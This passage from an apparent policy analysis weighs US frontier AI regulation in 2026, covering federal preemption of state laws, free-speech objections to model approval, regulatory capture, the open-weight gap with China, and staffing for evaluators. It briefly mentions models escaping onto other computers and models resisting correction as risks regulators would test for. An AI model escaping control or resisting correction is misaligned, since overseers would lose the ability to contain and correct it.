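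The FRONTIER Act would override laws like California's but let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, and the largest developers would face outside assessments that no state now requires. Under today's rules this is a fair exchange, provided that Congress funds the staff to carry it out. It looks worse over ten years, because the override has no end date and a state that noticed a new danger would have to wait for Congress. Restoring the draft's three-year limit would make Congress revisit the subject. In October, safety advocates objected to the wording on state laws in Anthropic's leaked draft, and Anthropic promised to revise it.

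The elections of 3 November 2026 had a clearer effect on the timetable than on the likely outcome. The bills now before Congress will lapse on 3 January, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect. The new Congress will therefore decide whether to override laws already in force in three states, which gives those states more to defend and companies more reason to bargain. The campaign also gave politicians evidence of public concern. In a September Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by The News International, three-quarters of Americans said AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage. Voters also approved nearly all the local ballot measures to restrict data centres, though mostly because of local concerns.

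Trump remains in office and, according to Duball, continues to oppose federal legislation. A party that controls a chamber can bring a bill to a vote, but without the president's consent, a binding federal law would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, which would require votes from both parties. Mike Johnson, the House Speaker before the election, called consensus on AI "elusive" in September. Without such a law, the states will continue to set most of the American rules.

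### Approval and free speech

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* raises the constitutional objection that drug-style approval of AI would be a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. American courts presume that such orders are invalid. Earlier cases about software give the objection some support. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the government could not require a licence to export encryption source code. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges issued another.

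Supporters of approval can reply that a model's weights are a working tool. Programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody learns much by reading billions of numbers. In 2001 another federal appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the ban targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. That reasoning fits a rule about a model's ability to break into computers well, but a rule about whether a model explains how to make a virus is harder to defend because the danger lies in the information itself.

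The strength of the objection also depends on the stage at which a rule applies. Developers have the best claim to be speaking when they publish weights for anyone to study. A company that trains a model and keeps it on its own computers has communicated nothing to the public, so limits on training compute should be easier to defend than limits on publication. They are still open to challenge, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, and a developer could argue that chips play the same role in AI.

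If courts treated the release of a model as speech, the main problem would be the burden of proof. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed advance review only if the censor decided quickly, went promptly to court and bore the burden of proving that the film was unprotected. Drug regulation places the burden on the maker. A government could not easily combine these approaches, so it might have to accept a weaker law in which an agency must persuade a judge before it can block a model. That law would resemble the draft Anthropic circulated, which safety advocates criticised for this feature.

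The United States has no approval regime for frontier models, so no court has ruled on one. The nearest current cases involve narrower laws, such as a California law, challenged by xAI, that makes developers disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to suspend the law, and California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that refusal, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. If xAI wins, SB 53's publication requirements could also be vulnerable, since both laws compel companies to speak. Requirements to report confidentially to a regulator would probably be safer from such challenges.

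xAI has also challenged a Minnesota ban on technology that makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. The court declined to suspend that ban mainly because xAI had sued late and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Its decision therefore offers little guidance on whether restricting what a model can do restricts speech.

Courts may matter most as protection against a regulator misusing its power. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in retaliation for its public criticism, not because of a credible threat (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). An official who can refuse permission for a model could punish critics in the same way. This risk is a strong argument for written criteria, short deadlines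 and early access to a judge. It is a weaker argument against giving officials that power at all, because the government retaliated against Anthropic with powers it already had.

### Privacy and state borders

Checking how companies use their chips raises a separate legal problem. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would do the checking, how they would protect what they learned, and whether a company could refuse. They compare monitoring software on chips with the 2016 dispute over the FBI's demand that Apple help unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI hired someone else to break into the phone before the court heard the case, so the legal question remained open. Bernabei and colleagues recommend collecting only what a rule needs, such as whether a training run crossed a compute threshold, and never the training data. That would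 reduce the legal risk, but the technology to confirm such a narrow fact about a frontier training run is not ready.

A state faces another legal obstacle if developers train their models elsewhere. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against other states' businesses or place clearly excessive burdens on that trade. Executive Order 14365 relies on this principle in its claim that states are regulating beyond their borders.

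The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised almost all the pork that Californians ate. The Court upheld the law and rejected the idea that effects outside the state nearly always make a state law invalid. By analogy, California could probably require a company to provide evidence about how it trained a model before selling the model to Californians, even if the cluster was in Texas.

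The analogy fails when the danger comes from training itself. If a company trains a model in Texas and never offers it in California, California has no sale to regulate, even though an escaped model could damage computers there. California might still have authority over companies headquartered in the state, as several leading developers are, but a developer could move to avoid a strict licence. Rules on training are therefore better suited to federal law than rules on sale are.

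### Regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, which means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The economic logic is sound. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would take 2 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.02 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. A large firm might welcome such a rule because it burdens smaller rivals more.

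High thresholds answer much of this charge, because they exempt most small firms. The charge is stronger against rules that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, could not meet. Those developers offer some of the cheapest alternatives to Anthropic's and OpenAI's products. Yet Amodei's plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs and releases, and the largest firms would have the most to lose from such a veto. Legislators can judge a proposal by working out whom it would burden, without determining its author's motives. Capture can also mean preventing rules, and Sacks, a technology investor, reportedly helped stop the first version of the June order.

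In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but argues that an industry should not design its own supervision. He thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. He adds that bank supervisors, unlike embedded evaluators, have government backing.

Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earned a fifth of that, $80,000, would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. An evaluator on equal pay would probably depend on funders with a stake in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

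METR's record since then is mixed. Anthropic let it publish a critical review in October but redacted important evidence from the next one in November. Karpf's criticism is therefore best read as a case for putting the evaluators' access, pay and right to publish into law, where companies cannot negotiate them, whereas Sacks's objection leads towards fewer rules. Amodei has since asked for legislation that includes embedded evaluators, so he and Karpf now disagree less about whether a law is needed than about who should write it.

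### China and open-weight models

The most common political argument against strict rules is that they would give China the lead in AI. In this argument, American companies would wait for permission while Chinese ones kept building, and the world would end up with the same dangerous systems under a less accountable government.

Recent measurements suggest the lead is short. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The two estimates are compatible because Raschka used general benchmarks,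 and a model can do well on those while lagging at hacking. Both leave out the stronger models that leading laboratories have not released, so the gap between the countries' best systems may be larger.

These gaps are a serious objection to a long pause by one country, since a year's delay would exceed either of them. They are a much weaker objection to the duties now in force, because publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident takes staff time but does not delay a training run. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days falls between these two cases. Lifland estimates that it would delay the automation of AI research by about two months, which is within the gap but would use up a good part of it.

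The argument also rests on the assumption that Chinese companies face no restraints and would not slow down if American ones did. Since 2023, China has required providers of public generative AI services to undergo security assessments and register, although those rules are mostly about content. To the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models, by distillation or by copying published methods, slower American progress would give them less to copy. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

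An American approval regime cannot solve the problem of open-weight models from developers that never apply to it. If a closed model gains a dangerous hacking ability, anyone may be able to download a similar model from such a developer about half a year later. This delay is far shorter than the two years that gains in training efficiency alone would suggest. Approval would therefore give governments and companies months to repair software, and would be worth having only if they used that time. The delay would help less against biological weapons, where defences take longer to build.

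Export controls are a partial answer because they can preserve a lead that the United States could use to work on safety. If they kept Chinese developers a year behind, a three-month review would use up a quarter of the lead instead of all of it. But chip controls do not stop anyone from downloading a model or training another one to imitate its answers, and they give China a stronger reason to make its own chips.

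An international agreement would address the competition directly, but existing ones are weak. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, support the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the agreement contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still be useful, since an escaped agent can reach another country's computers within seconds. But an agreement without the two leading countries gives neither any assurance that the other will slow down.

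A stronger agreement could take years. Bernabei and colleagues note that seven years passed between the first American proposals for international control of nuclear material and the speech that began serious talks. Governments needed three more years to negotiate the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency and another year to bring it into force. Allies can also be reluctant. France's AI Commission complained that President Biden's 2023 order would strengthen American dominance by slowing other countries' AI development.

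### Who would do the work

Even an ideal law would need specialist staff to enforce it. A regulator that approves models needs engineers who can design tests, security specialists who can attack a developer's safeguards, and lawyers who can defend a refusal in court. Without them, it would either approve whatever it received, as the law's supporters fear, or delay everything, as its opponents fear. A hurried law could take effect before the regulator has hired these specialists.

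Outside evaluations now under way give a rough idea of the staff a regulator would need. Apollo's study of one question at OpenAI takes six people four months, or 24 person-months. At that rate, a regulator that examined Amodei's four risks at five developers twice a year would carry out 40 assessments, taking 960 person-months, or the work of 80 full-time specialists. At the $400,000 salaries that Karpf mentions, they would cost $32 million a year, less than a fifth of the estimated cost of computation for one training run at the 10^26 threshold. Support staff, computing power and security would add to the cost, but a government could afford it and could recover it through fees, as New York plans to do.

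Recruitment is harder because the ordinary federal pay scale stops at roughly $200,000, about half the entry-level salary that Karpf saw advertised. There are also few specialists, and the companies need them too. Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator that depends on two or three large clients risks losing much of its income if it offends any of them.

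Existing agencies have only some of what a regulator would need. The NSA has expertise in hacking, which helps explain why the June order gave it the tests, but not in judging whether a model will resist correction. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a broader task, though even OpenAI's plan would make the center's evaluations compulsory only once the center had enough staff. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department much more work but no new funding except fees.

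Congress could begin to close this gap before settling the dispute over approval. It could fund the evaluators, allow higher pay for them, and bar them for a time from working for companies they had examined. Giving a small public team compulsory access would also train examiners for any later approval regime. Bernabei and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the main constraint on new regulation was political feasibility, not technology. That may be true of passing a law, but an agency set up in 2027 would still need time to find 80 people able to enforce it.
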